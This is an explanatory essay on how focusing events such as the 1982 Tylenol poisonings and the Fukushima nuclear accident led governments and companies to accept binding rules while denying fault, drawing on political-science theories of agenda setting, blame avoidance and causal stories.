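# How focusing events let governments and firms accept binding constraints without admitting fault

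## What is a focusing event, and what counts as accepting a rule without admitting fault?

A focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time and that draws attention to a policy problem. Political scientists apply the term to oil spills, air crashes, earthquakes and similar events, some of which lead to new laws. After some of these events, governments and companies have accepted binding rules while maintaining that somebody or something else caused the harm. The poisoning of Tylenol capsules in Chicago in 1982 is the clearest case, because somebody else did cause the harm.

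### The Tylenol poisonings

On September 29, 1982, Adam Janus, who lived in a Chicago suburb, took two capsules of the painkiller Extra-Strength Tylenol and died within hours. His brother and sister-in-law, grieving at his house, took capsules from the same bottle and also died. Within days, cyanide in the capsules had killed seven people. Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary McNeil made Tylenol, recalled Extra-Strength capsules in the Chicago area on October 1. According to HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* (2020), it extended the recall nationwide on October 5, at a cost of about $100 million in stock, and offered a $100,000 reward for the culprit. No one has been convicted of the murders. One man went to prison for trying to extort money from the company, but investigators never established that he had poisoned any capsules.

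The evidence for an outside cause was physical and fairly strong. Arthur Hull Hayes, commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), presented it to a House subcommittee on October 15. A bill file of the Alaska State Legislature (1983) contains his testimony and the full text of the rule that followed. The poisoned capsules came from two plants, in Pennsylvania and Texas, and were made in three different months, yet all the deaths occurred around Chicago within a few days. Cyanide begins to break down a gelatin capsule after six or seven days. The capsules from the victims' bottles were only beginning to deteriorate, although the first two lots had left for Chicago in mid-August. The FDA and other agencies tested 1.7 million capsules and found no cyanide outside the Chicago area. Somebody had most likely taken bottles from shops, put poison in some of the capsules and returned the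 bottles to the shelves.

The federal rule came quickly, and the industry helped write it. On October 3 Hayes suggested that the Proprietary Association, the trade body for nonprescription drug makers, set up a task force on packaging. The next day Cook County, which contains Chicago, passed an ordinance requiring sealed containers. A day later Richard Schweiker, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, asked the FDA to start drafting a national rule, and on October 14 the association's board recommended that the agency adopt one. The FDA published the rule on November 5, thirty-seven days after the first deaths, without the usual round of public comment beforehand because it judged delay dangerous. Makers had to put most nonprescription drugs in packages with a seal or other barrier that would make tampering visible. The first deadline was February 1983. A product without such a package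 counted as adulterated or misbranded under federal law.

Two days before publication, Johnson & Johnson (1982) wrote to Schweiker in support, calling a uniform federal regulation "necessary to restore consumer confidence". The company attributed the deaths to "criminal tampering" and wrote that abandoning the Tylenol brand would mean yielding to "a new form of economic terrorism". It did not concede any failing in the old, unsealed bottle in the letter. The Christian Science Monitor's *US revises package rules for over-the-counter drugs* (1982) likewise described the industry as backing the government.

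It was an easy rule to accept, though. The FDA estimated, in the text in the Alaska State Legislature file, that it would cost about one or two cents a package, and thought the big manufacturers planned to make the change even without a rule. The federal rule also overrode differing state and local ones, so companies that sold nationwide didn't have to design different packages for different places. The companies also weren't giving up a long fight against a federal rule, since the FDA had never before treated tampering as a problem for the whole industry.

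The industry accepted seals, but when legislators later tried to restrict capsules themselves, the Proprietary Association fought them, as its chairman told members in Pink Sheet's *PA Forestalled Congressionally Mandated Ad Warnings for Aspirin Products in Lobbying Effort*. There was a reasonable case for a restriction. According to the FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1994), every known death from contaminated nonprescription drugs involved two-piece hard gelatin capsules, and three of those deaths came in 1986, after the packaging rule had taken full effect. The agency still leaned against a ban, partly because of the benefits that the manufacturers' association claimed for capsules.

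### Streams, windows and Birkland's definition

The standard account of how a policy can move this fast comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who published it in 1984. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises it as three streams that run through a political system more or less independently. The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to believe government should fix. The policy stream consists of solutions that specialists develop, often long before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the public mood. Change becomes possible when the streams meet during a short opening that Kingdon called a policy window. A crisis can open one, and so can a determined advocate who promotes a ready-made solution.

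The Chicago case fits this account well. The deaths supplied the problem. The solution was already in the shops in the form of film wrappers, blister packs and foil seals, and the FDA guessed that 10 to 30 percent of the affected packages already used something of the kind. The agency could also require them without a new law from Congress. Political pressure came from a cabinet secretary who wanted action, a House subcommittee that was holding hearings, and local governments that were threatening to pass differing ordinances. If sealing a bottle had required a new invention or an act of Congress, the response to the same seven deaths might have been much slower.

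Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for disasters but also for powerful symbols and even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland gave it a narrower definition in 1997, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) treats as the standard one for disasters. Under this definition, the event must be sudden and relatively rare. It must do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm, and the harm must fall on a definable area or community of interest. Policymakers and the public must learn of the event at virtually the same time.

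The Tylenol poisonings meet the criterion of suddenness, and they meet that of rarity with a small reservation. Hayes called tampering "uncommon and sporadic" in his testimony, but the Alaska State Legislature file also shows that the FDA had required seals on eye products in 1972 because shoppers were using the products in the store and returning them to the shelf. Seven people died, and the possible future harm was larger, since an unsealed bottle in any other town was just as easy to open. The deaths were concentrated in one metropolitan area, though they could equally be said to have threatened a community of interest, everyone who bought capsules off the shelf. Officials and the public learned of the danger together, because the FDA issued a warning on September 30, the day a county medical examiner reported the deaths.

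DeLeo and colleagues checked COVID-19 against the same elements and found that only the harm clearly fitted, although many commentators called the pandemic a focusing event. It was rare but, for American policymakers, hardly sudden. Chinese officials reported a cluster of infections on December 31, 2019, and community spread in the United States was discovered only in late February. The pandemic struck the whole world, and American health officials were preparing for it well before most of the public was paying attention. The definition therefore excludes one of the largest crises in modern history, because it is meant to pick out a particular mechanism, shared surprise, which has little to do with size.

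Birkland spoke of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell in advance which ones will focus attention, and his measurements of attention and legislation support this caution. Much depends on who is organised to respond. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after an event, and that the outcome varies with the kind of event and the make-up of the policy community. No part of his definition concerns blame, so a murderer, a storm or a negligent company can each produce a focusing event.

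### Attention, promises and enforceable duties

Saying that a disaster "led to action" may mean that it got attention, drew a promise, or produced an enforceable duty. Scholars who followed Kingdon distinguish between these outcomes. According to Signé's review, Herweg and colleagues divide the policy window into two, one for getting a proposal onto the agenda and another for getting it adopted. Øvald argues that the agenda window yields only a commitment to act, which other people must then negotiate into law.

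The Tylenol case went through all of this in five weeks. It had everyone's attention by October 1. McNeil then said it was developing tamper-resistant packaging for its entire range, and the trade association endorsed a standard. The FDA could have relied on these promises, but it chose to issue a rule. In it, the agency praised the industry's voluntary efforts and concluded that, with public health at stake, it should ensure the result by "a binding regulation". The regulation changed little for companies that already planned to seal their bottles, but it mattered for those that might have put off the expense once press coverage faded.

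COVID-19 had a different outcome. DeLeo and colleagues found that the pandemic dominated the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* far more than any earlier outbreak in their data, and Congress passed eleven related laws between March and the third quarter of 2020. Those laws paid for relief, testing and care, or loosened existing programmes. DeLeo and colleagues judged that none of them changed policies or institutions to prevent a similar crisis. Their data cover only the early response, but that response shows that an event can draw enormous attention and prompt a great deal of legislation without placing anyone under a new duty of prevention.

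Promises and duties differ in who can enforce them. The usual instruments run roughly as follows, from the firmest outside enforcement to none.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|
| Statute, or a regulation with statutory authority | Public agencies and prosecutors, through the courts; sometimes private parties too |
| Court order | The court itself, which can punish disobedience as contempt |
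| Contract | The other party, by suing or going to arbitration |
| Treaty | The other member states, through diplomatic or economic pressure, or before a tribunal if the members have accepted one |
| Voluntary commitment | Nobody, by legal means; customers, investors and voters can withdraw their support |

Everything above the last row is a binding constraint, meaning a limit that someone else can enforce. Treaties rank low in the table despite their full legal force, because no police force or sheriff backs them. The order doesn't show how demanding a commitment is. Johnson & Johnson brought Tylenol back with three seals: glued flaps on the box, a plastic band round the cap and foil beneath it. The 1982 regulation required one tamper-resistant feature, and the FDA didn't raise that to two for unsealed hard capsules until 1989. The company did more than the law required, but it was free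 to drop the extra seals.

### Three senses of "without fault"

Refusing to admit fault, denying it and being free of it are different things. A company that settles a case without saying whether it did wrong is refusing to admit fault. One that insists it behaved properly, or blames a criminal or a storm, is denying fault. Whether it is actually at fault depends on its conduct, which other people have to judge against some standard. The company's own statements don't settle the question, because a guilty company can deny fault and an innocent one may stay silent on its lawyers' advice.

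Johnson & Johnson was close to blameless. Investigators cleared it of wrongdoing, HeinOnline reports, and the FDA later confirmed that the packaging had met every federal requirement of the day. The company could also credibly deny fault. When it settled the families' lawsuits in 1991 for an undisclosed sum, its spokesman maintained that it could not have anticipated or prevented the crime. But in 1982 its advisers doubted that a denial would help much. Alan Hilburg, who worked for the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller, recalled in Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022) that they had concluded the public would judge the company by its response rather than by the cause of the crisis.

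Even so, a company can comply with the rules of the day and still be at fault. Seals were cheap and available, and the eye-product rule shows that the FDA had known for ten years that strangers could contaminate medicines on a shop shelf. Its general rules already required drug containers to protect against "foreseeable" outside factors, but the agency explained in 1982 that it had never meant these to include tampering. That explanation protected the regulator as well as the manufacturer, since members of Congress were criticising the FDA for not having considered the danger. DeLeo and colleagues draw on the political scientist Deborah Stone's work on causal stories, which explain why a harm happened and assign responsibility for it. They observe that calling an event unforeseeable moves the blame from people to chance. The murderer caused these deaths and the company broke no rule, but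 it is harder to settle whether a careful manufacturer would have sealed the bottle sooner.

A new safety rule implies that the old practice was not good enough, which seems to give an actor that denies wrongdoing a strong reason to oppose it. Johnson & Johnson still had good reasons to support one. It needed customers to trust the product again, it wanted one national standard, and the culprit was so plainly somebody else that supporting the rule did not hurt its reputation. Most actors are in a weaker position after a disaster. The outside cause they blame is often disputed, only part of the story, or false. The rule may cost far more than two cents a package, and they may have spent years fighting it. The puzzle is why an actor in that position would agree to be bound while still saying that it did nothing wrong.

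## Why does accepting a new rule look like an admission?

When a company or a ministry accepts a new precaution after a disaster, people ask why it hadn't done so already. The reason may be innocent. Perhaps nobody knew of the danger, or the precaution seemed too expensive for such a remote risk. But a plaintiff's lawyer or an opposition politician will suggest a worse reason. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, worried about such suggestions for years before its 2011 accident, and afterwards described that worry in unusual detail.

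### Why officials fear blame more than they want credit

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones. He traced this to a "negativity bias" among voters, who react more strongly to real or possible losses than to gains. If a policy makes one group of voters $100 richer and an equally large group $100 poorer, then by Weaver's account the politician who passed it loses more support than they gain. He described eight strategies that politicians use to avoid blame.

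| Strategy | What the politician does |
|---|---|
| Limit the agenda | Keeps the unpopular choice from coming up |
| Redefine the issue | Looks for a version of the choice that hides or spreads the losses |
| Throw good money after bad | Pays to spare the losers, at least for a while |
| Pass the buck | Makes somebody else take the decision |
| Find a scapegoat | Blames another person or group |
| Jump on the bandwagon | Drops an unpopular position and joins the winning side |
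| Circle the wagons | Acts together with others, so that opponents cannot single anyone out |
| "Stop me before I kill again" | Gives up the power to choose |

A focusing event makes it very hard to limit the agenda, since people are already talking about the problem. Politicians can still deny fault by passing the buck or finding a scapegoat, but some of the other strategies lead towards a new rule. A politician who has opposed a safety law for years can jump on the bandwagon once the law is popular. He can also give up his own discretion. Weaver noted that politicians sometimes do this even when keeping their discretion would let them claim credit. Legislators who tie pensions to inflation, for instance, lose the chance to announce an increase before an election, but they no longer have to vote on pensions every year.

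So fear of blame sets officials against a binding constraint when accepting it would look like an admission that they had acted wrongly before. Just changing one's mind is politically damaging where politics revolves around blame. A 2013 Brookings analysis of American politics linked such politics to stalemate in Congress, where politicians portray compromise as a betrayal of principle.

### How a precaution becomes evidence against a firm

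Other people can use a company's precautions against it. If a chemical company fits a second safety valve after an explosion, the injured workers' lawyers will point out that such valves were available before the accident, that the company could afford one and that it would probably have worked. Those points matter in a negligence case, which depends largely on what a reasonably careful company would have done. A prosecutor may make a similar argument about individual managers, but usually has to prove more about what they knew. The company's insurer may contest its insurance claim by arguing that the company knew of a hazard and did not disclose it.

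These arguments all concern the explosion that has already happened. The company may be more worried about its other plants, which are still running with one valve. If it says a second valve is necessary, people who live near those plants will ask why it doesn't shut them until the valves arrive, and a regulator or a judge may ask too.

A company that adds a precaution after an explosion was not necessarily careless before it. It may have learned something from the explosion that nobody could have known beforehand, and a careful company should be free to act on what it learns. Some legal systems keep later repairs out of evidence partly for that reason, but neighbours and newspapers can still treat the repairs as an admission. Even before any accident, a company therefore has a reason to avoid saying that a precaution is needed, and TEPCO avoided saying so.

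### Fukushima and the wave that TEPCO had calculated

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded its emergency generators. Without power, workers could not cool the reactors properly, and three reactor cores were damaged. About 150,000 people had to leave the area, according to the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012).

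TEPCO at first attributed the accident to the size of the tsunami. In a supplementary volume to its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Investigation Report*, published in December 2011, the company maintained that the tsunami "far exceeded anything that had been predicted". A few pages later, it described its own earlier estimates, which make that claim hard to accept as it stands.

| Date of estimate | Basis | Height in metres |
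|---|---|---|
| 1966 | The Chilean tsunami of 1960, the highest observed at a nearby port | 3.1 |
| 2002 | A method published by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.4 to 5.7 |
| Spring 2008 | A magnitude 8.3 earthquake in the ocean trench off Fukushima | 8.4 to 10.2, with flooding to 15.7 |
| December 2008 | Proposed models of an earthquake in the year 869 | 8.6 to 8.9 |
| February 2009 | The 2002 method with newer tide and sea-floor data | 5.4 to 6.1 |

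The 2011 flood reached about 14 metres, according to the parliamentary commission's drawing of the plant. Three years earlier, TEPCO had calculated that a flood could reach even higher. It dismissed the result as resting on "mere assumptions with no actual basis", asked the Society of Civil Engineers to study the matter, and kept protecting the plant against waves of about six metres. On March 7, 2011, four days before the disaster, TEPCO explained the calculation to its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which did not tell it to act immediately.

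In TEPCO's defence, an engineer could honestly have doubted the calculated figure of 15.7 metres. It was based on a government research body's 2002 opinion that a large earthquake could occur anywhere along that stretch of the trench. But that body had not supplied a model of where and how the sea floor would move, and it had not envisaged several sections of the fault breaking together, as they did in 2011. The government's main disaster council had not examined earthquakes in the trench off Fukushima.

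This defence is weak because the company did not need to know the exact height. Since 2006 both TEPCO and NISA had known that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. Watertight doors and spare power supplies on higher ground would have helped against a wave of almost any size. Engineers call this approach defence in depth, which means assuming that one barrier will fail and preparing another behind it. TEPCO (2012) conceded in slides dated October 12 that it could have acted on that principle with the tsunami estimates it already had.

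In July 2012, after interviewing 1,167 people, the National Diet of Japan's commission called the Fukushima accident "clearly 'manmade'", a product of collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It judged that all the direct causes had been foreseeable, and it accused TEPCO of blaming the tsunami to avoid responsibility. This contradicted the company's own investigators. *Commission investigating Fukushima concludes accident was “man-made” disaster* (2012), an editorial from the Hiroshima Peace Media Center, pointed out that they had blamed the tsunami.

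Some of the commission's conclusions are better supported than others. It argued that the earthquake had damaged safety equipment before the tsunami arrived, but presented this as a possibility in one passage and as an established fact in another, while the equipment was inaccessible inside the reactor containers. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also traced the disaster to Japanese culture and wrote that other Japanese in the same positions might well have acted the same way. That explanation leaves hardly anyone in particular responsible. The argument that the disaster was foreseeable is stronger because it rests on warnings that TEPCO and NISA received and discussed.

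### What TEPCO was afraid of

Between 1994 and 2002, at the government's request, TEPCO installed vents and linked the power supplies of neighbouring reactors to guard against severe accidents, meaning those bad enough to damage a reactor core. It then stopped adding such measures because, according to the slides of October 2012, it feared "litigation risks" if it admitted that more were necessary. It also feared that new measures would alarm people living near the plants and strengthen the anti-nuclear movement, and that it might have to shut the plants until the measures were in place. Similarly, it feared that the plant might have to close immediately if the public learned of its tsunami studies.

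TEPCO put the difficulty more bluntly two months later in its *Reassessment of Fukushima Nuclear Accident and Outline of Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2012). It recalled thinking that if it recognised the need for such measures, it would struggle to explain that the existing plant was "completely safe". Because it had promised complete safety, it could not easily propose to make the plant safer. If it had promised only a low and falling risk, it could have added a safety barrier every year without contradicting itself.

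The fear extended to rules for the whole industry. In its reform plan of March 2013, TEPCO said that the Federation of Electric Power Companies, to which it belonged, had strongly opposed the government's idea of making severe-accident measures compulsory. One reason was a lawsuit to cancel the permit for Ikata, a nuclear plant that belonged to a different company, Shikoku Electric. The federation feared that new requirements would hurt the defence. Presumably the plaintiffs could have asked why the state had licensed a plant without protections that it now considered essential.

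Foreign accidents raised the same problem. After a flood cut power at the Blayais plant in France in 1999, TEPCO looked into the causes but gave little thought to what such a flood would do at its own plants. According to the reform plan, TEPCO worried that acknowledging a situation beyond the plant's design might lead to a long shutdown or the loss of its operating permit, and it did not want the expense or the extra work.

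Regulators were in much the same position. The National Diet of Japan's commission found that they were reluctant to write new rules because they had committed themselves so firmly to the idea that nuclear plants were safe. NISA, the nuclear safety regulator, told operators that they need not consider a total loss of power, then asked them to write the justification for leaving it out. The commission had to use its legal powers to get the evidence of this from NISA.

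These documents are unusually direct evidence of a motive, since companies rarely write that they avoided a safety measure for fear of what it would imply. But TEPCO wrote them after the accident, when it needed to persuade people that it had changed and was presenting new defences at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another of its nuclear plants. They also don't independently confirm the parliamentary commission's similar finding about lawsuits, because TEPCO's task force listed the commission's report among its sources. And fear of admission was only one of the causes that TEPCO named. It said the root cause was a "fixed idea" that a severe accident from a loss of power was unlikely, and it also mentioned cost and weak engineering skills. Managers who believed the plant was safe would have had little reason to add safety measures even without a fear of admitting fault.

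The company eventually gave up the natural-disaster explanation. DW's *Fukushima report faults TEPCO* (2012) contrasted the October statement with earlier criticism that the company was dodging responsibility. In its plan of March 2013, two years after the disaster, TEPCO wrote that the cause "should not be treated merely as a natural disaster" and that ample preparation might have prevented the accident. This was a judgment on the organisation, and most of the criticism fell on its former managers. Criminal proceedings against individuals revealed how management had put off tsunami measures, according to the International House of Japan (2026), but the courts acquitted the former executives who stood trial because the judges were not convinced that they could have foreseen such a tsunami. An organisation can therefore admit that it should have prepared while its leaders successfully deny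 that they committed a crime.

### Three ways to avoid blame

In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood divided blame avoidance into three strategies: presentation, delegation and choice of policy. Presentation means arguing about what happened, how bad it was and who caused it. TEPCO's statement in December 2011 that the tsunami exceeded every prediction is an example.

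Delegation means giving somebody else the decision, and with it the likely blame. NISA, the nuclear regulator, knew that the Fukushima reactors needed reinforcement to meet new earthquake guidelines, but it left the operator, TEPCO, to act on its own initiative. By the time of the accident, TEPCO had done none of the required work on Units 1 to 3. The National Diet of Japan's commission described regulators' habit of letting operators apply rules voluntarily as a way to avoid their direct responsibilities.

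Officials and managers can also choose a policy because it will be easy to defend later. A common example is following an accepted procedure, which lets them say they did what everyone else did. In its slides of October 2012, TEPCO admitted that it had relied too heavily on the Society of Civil Engineers' tsunami method. Its managers trusted the society's authority, and the people responsible for equipment accepted the resulting figures without checking how cautious they were. They may simply have respected the experts, but using the method also let the company defend itself in 2011 by stressing that all of Japan's nuclear operators used it.

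### Does denial pay?

TEPCO and its regulators acted as though admitting a weakness would hurt them more than denying it. Experiments on blame only partly support this belief.

In *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (2016), Oliver James and colleagues tested whether delegation protects politicians from blame. They asked about 1,000 people in England how much they blamed local politicians for badly maintained streets, and varied what each group read about who managed the work. People blamed the politicians more when they read that the politicians managed it themselves than when they read nothing about the arrangements. Compared with direct management, handing the work to a unit of public employees inside the council reduced the blame. Hiring a private firm, the form of delegation that people most readily suspect of being a dodge, did not detectably reduce it.

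In experiments including those in *Managing Blame* (1991), Kathleen McGraw compared the excuses and justifications politicians give for unpopular decisions. A politician who offers an excuse accepts that the result was bad but denies full responsibility, for example by pointing to circumstances or colleagues. One who offers a justification accepts responsibility but argues that the decision was right, or less harmful than it seems. Justifications generally worked better. Blaming an outside cause is a kind of excuse, so the public may not readily accept it. But McGraw studied deliberate political choices, and people may be readier to excuse an accident with a visible natural trigger.

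The best evidence in favour of denial comes from *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), by Peter Kim and colleagues. Participants judged an accountant who was applying for a job and had been accused of filing an incorrect tax return in an earlier one. The accusation was either that she had not known the tax rules well enough or that she had broken them on purpose, and she either apologised or denied responsibility. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation concerned her competence, but less when it concerned her integrity. A plausible reason is that people forgive a mistake by someone who promises to learn, but take a confession of dishonesty as evidence of bad character.

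Kim and colleagues also found that denial worked better when later evidence pointed to innocence, and apology worked better when it pointed to guilt. Johnson & Johnson was in the better position because the investigation supported its account. TEPCO denied that anyone had predicted such a wave, although its own files contained the calculation, so it risked being blamed for both the poor preparation and the denial. The study concerned job applicants, though, and people may forgive a person more readily than a corporation after a nuclear accident.

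David Miller and Andrew Reeves's *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (2022) comes closest to the situation of a government after a disaster. It used survey experiments to compare elected executives who claimed the blame for a crisis with executives who deflected it. The public judged those who claimed it more favourably. This contradicts the usual advice to deflect blame, at least when the leader's concern is public opinion.

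But these experiments measured what people thought of somebody, while TEPCO feared court rulings and plant closures. An apology that wins back a customer may also help a plaintiff, and greater public trust does not make up for losing an operating permit. Companies sometimes try to satisfy both audiences by expressing regret without conceding a failing, as TEPCO did in December 2011. It apologised for the public's "anxiety and inconveniences" and regretted that it had been unable to prevent the damage to the reactor cores, but still insisted that nobody had predicted a tsunami of that size.

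## How can an event supply both an outside cause and a reason to change?

TEPCO first used the Fukushima tsunami as an excuse and later as a reason to build new defences. The two positions are compatible in principle, because a wave can be impossible to predict until it comes and an obvious danger afterwards. But TEPCO's own calculations had undermined the excuse. Anyone who wants to use an event both ways needs an account of its cause that other people will believe, and after most disasters those people can choose among several accounts.

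### Stone's four causal stories

Deborah Stone's "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989) classifies accounts of what caused a problem by whether somebody acted on purpose and whether anybody intended the result.

| | Somebody intended the result | Nobody intended the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Purposeful action** | Intentional: a person knowingly did harm, as in an assault | Inadvertent: a person chose to act but did not mean the harm, which came from ignorance, carelessness or neglect |
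| **Unguided action** | Mechanical: a machine, or people behaving like one, carried out somebody else's design | Accidental: nature or chance |

Maricopa's *Developing Causal Stories*, a college textbook chapter, lists fires, hurricanes, floods and some ill health as accidental causes. Its examples of intentional causes include cigarette manufacturers and companies that chose higher profits over controlling pollution. Some cases can be put in either category. One account may attribute a smoker's lung disease to bad luck and another to a manufacturer's choices, and people argued for years over whether the flood at Fukushima was an accident.

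Stone was mainly interested in that kind of argument. Victims and reformers try to move a harm out of the accidental category, while those under suspicion try to keep it there. They argue because people use a causal story to decide who should stop doing something, who should pay, who deserves punishment and who has the skill or authority to fix the problem.

The contamination of the water supply in Walkerton, a small town in Ontario, shows how the choice of causal story affects what a government needs to do. In May 2000, heavy rain washed bacteria from cattle manure into one of the town's wells. Seven people died and about 2,300 fell ill. In the accidental story, the rain was the cause and nobody had done wrong, so the province needed only to help the victims and perhaps find the town a safer well.

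But the brothers who ran the waterworks had for years added too little chlorine and written false readings in the logs. They meant to deceive their inspectors, though not to hurt anyone, so an account that focuses on the deception comes close to Stone's intentional story. Such an account supports a prosecution and new managers, but little change in other towns, whose managers may be honest.

In the inadvertent story, the duty to act shifts to the provincial government. Ontario had cut its environment ministry's budget and stopped testing town water in its own laboratories. It had not required the private laboratories that took over to report bad results to health officials. Nobody in the government wanted contaminated water, but in this story the province still had to write stricter laws and pay for inspectors.

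A mechanical story fits less well. The private laboratory detected the contamination and told its client, the waterworks, which hid the result. One could say that the laboratory was only following the arrangement it was given, and that its designers should change it. This account is hard to separate from the inadvertent story, since the designers presumably did not intend the outcome.

The public inquiry, led by the judge Dennis O'Connor, found some truth in most of these accounts. They are compatible as descriptions of what happened, since it rained, the brothers lied and the province had cut its oversight, but they differ on who has to do something about it.

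### The usual outside causes

An outside cause is one that a government or company says was beyond its control. After a disaster, governments and companies usually choose such a cause from a short list, and each choice suggests a different kind of rule.

| Outside cause | What the actor can claim | Kind of rule it invites | Who must do most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | No one could have stopped the storm or earthquake | Building standards, limits on where people build, warning systems | Builders, landowners, public agencies |
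| An enemy | A hostile group attacked us | Guards, screening, surveillance, information-sharing | Security services, and people who use the protected place |
| A rogue individual | One person broke the rules | Vetting, access controls, tamper-proof designs | Employers, manufacturers |
| A supplier | We bought a faulty part or ingredient | Inspection, certification, records of origin | Suppliers and their buyers |
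| An unprecedented technology | Nobody had seen it fail in this way | Tests before release, licences, reports of failures | Developers and operators |

A government or firm stands to gain from an account of the event that leads to a rule binding someone else. If it can't get that, the next best outcome is usually a rule that binds it and all its competitors equally.

Whether a cause is outside depends on who is citing it. A feed supplier is outside a farm, and a farm is outside the agriculture ministry, but the supplier cannot call its own feed an outside cause. The claim about technology is the weakest in the table because the actor making it may have built the technology. In that case, only the knowledge of how the technology would fail was outside the actor, so the claim depends on nobody having had that knowledge.

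It also matters which outsider people blame. On March 11, 2004, three days before a general election, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The Spanish government blamed ETA, the Basque separatist group it had long fought. Evidence soon pointed to Islamist militants instead, and many voters connected the attack with the government's support for the war in Iraq. Both groups were enemies, but an attack by ETA would have seemed to justify the government's policy toward ETA, while an Islamist attack helped to discredit its support for the war. The governing party lost the election.

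### Crisis exploitation

Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2008) set out their theory of such disputes in *Conclusions*, the last chapter of a book of case studies. In their account, a crisis upsets people's confidence in existing arrangements and in those who run them. Officeholders, opposition parties, interest groups and others then try to use the disruption for their own ends, which the three call crisis exploitation. The term covers well-meant uses as well as cynical ones, so it applies equally to a minister who blames a storm to avoid criticism and to an engineer who uses the storm to get a dam repaired.

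They compete by offering rival frames, meaning interpretations of the event that favour one response over another. They dispute how grave the event was, what caused it, who was responsible and what should change. These framing contests take place in newspapers, parliaments, courts and official inquiries. Officeholders have advantages in ordinary politics, but Boin and colleagues found that they could not count on controlling these debates.

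The dispute over an event's severity comes first, because an event that people regard as trivial gives nobody a reason to act. In 1998 the authorities told about three million people in Sydney to boil their tap water after tests found parasites in it, but health officials detected no rise in illness. People could reasonably call this a false alarm or a warning about a badly run system. "Crisis Exploitation", a 2009 article that included the Sydney case, distinguished between treating an event as an unfortunate incident without wider meaning, as a threat to arrangements worth defending, and as proof that the arrangements were bad. An actor that wants to accept a new rule without admitting fault will generally prefer the second position, because it makes the danger serious enough to justify the rule without discrediting what the actor did before.

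People can agree about a cause and still disagree about responsibility. The terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, plainly came from an enemy, but Americans then asked why nobody had seen them coming. Boin and colleagues observed that an inquiry into a seemingly incomprehensible crisis almost always discovers earlier warnings, however scattered or ambiguous. Blame then depends on how far up the hierarchy those warnings went. If senior people never received them, their subordinates are blamed. If senior people received them and did nothing, the crisis threatens the leadership. The commission on the September 11 attacks took a middle course by blaming "a failure of imagination" and tracing it to how institutions worked.

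Responsibility can also be shared so widely that few people have reason to fear it. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Michael Brown resigned as head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency. A House committee later described the response as a "national failure" at every level, inside and outside government. Boin and colleagues thought this verdict probably relieved agencies and officials who had feared being singled out.

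### Keeping office and changing policy

The 2009 article distinguishes two contests that follow a crisis. In one, officeholders try to keep their positions and reputations while critics try to damage them. In the other, defenders of a policy try to keep it or limit the changes while reformers press for something new. Officeholders can lose one contest and win the other, or they can give way on policy to protect their positions, as they do when they accept a rule without admitting fault.

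The 2008 chapter compares fourteen crises and records separately what happened to leaders and to policies. The combinations vary widely. After September 11, President George W. Bush became more popular and American security policy changed fundamentally. Belgian ministers resigned over dioxin in the food supply in 1999, and their parties lost an election, but policy changed only slightly. When a hall collapsed in Israel, a commission urged major restructuring, but there were no consequences for leaders or policy. After Walkerton, Ontario made major changes to its water law, and the premier suffered modest political damage.

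Expert committees help to separate decisions about reform from disputes over blame. When a crisis exposes weaknesses in a particular field, such as drinking water or nuclear safety, a government can ask specialists to recommend reforms within that field. Boin and colleagues noted that this often takes the issue out of front-line politics. The specialists can then propose a demanding rule without anyone having to decide whether the prime minister is to blame, though the committee may equally let the issue drop.

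The 2009 article extended the comparison to fifteen cases. It argued that officeholders do better when people accept that a crisis came from outside, and worse when people trace it to the government's own policies or agencies. The physical origin of a crisis is a poor guide to which explanation people will accept. Sorting the earlier chapter's fourteen cases by how they began, which the chapter doesn't do, gives these results.

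| How the crisis began | Cases | Leaders strengthened | Leaders escaped harm | Leaders damaged | Policy reform beyond fine tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazard, attack or other crime | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Technical or regulatory breakdown | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Leaders gained politically only in the first group, after September 11 and after the 2002 Elbe floods in Germany. But the worst political damage also occurred in this group, in Spain after the Madrid bombings and in Belgium after the crimes of Marc Dutroux, who kidnapped and murdered children while the police repeatedly missed chances to catch him. Having an outside culprit did not protect the Belgian government, because people also blamed the police.

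The last column is more surprising, because crises that began with nature or a criminal led to policy reform more often than breakdowns did. An outside origin evidently does not prevent change, but these counts can't support much more than that. Boin and colleagues warned that their cases were not a sample fit for systematic comparison, and the book's contributors had chosen them for different purposes. The Spanish reform was the withdrawal of troops from Iraq, which the opposition had promised before the bombings. NASA overhauled its safety practices after the Challenger shuttle disaster, but the chapter counts this as fine tuning.

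### Blame for the event and blame for the response

Even a convincing outside cause excuses officeholders only for the event itself. According to later work on crises, governing during a crisis exposes officeholders to a different amount of blame than governing the crisis itself. When a flood comes, the finance minister is governing during a crisis. The minister who has to send the boats is governing the crisis, and people can blame that minister for a late evacuation even though rain caused the flood.

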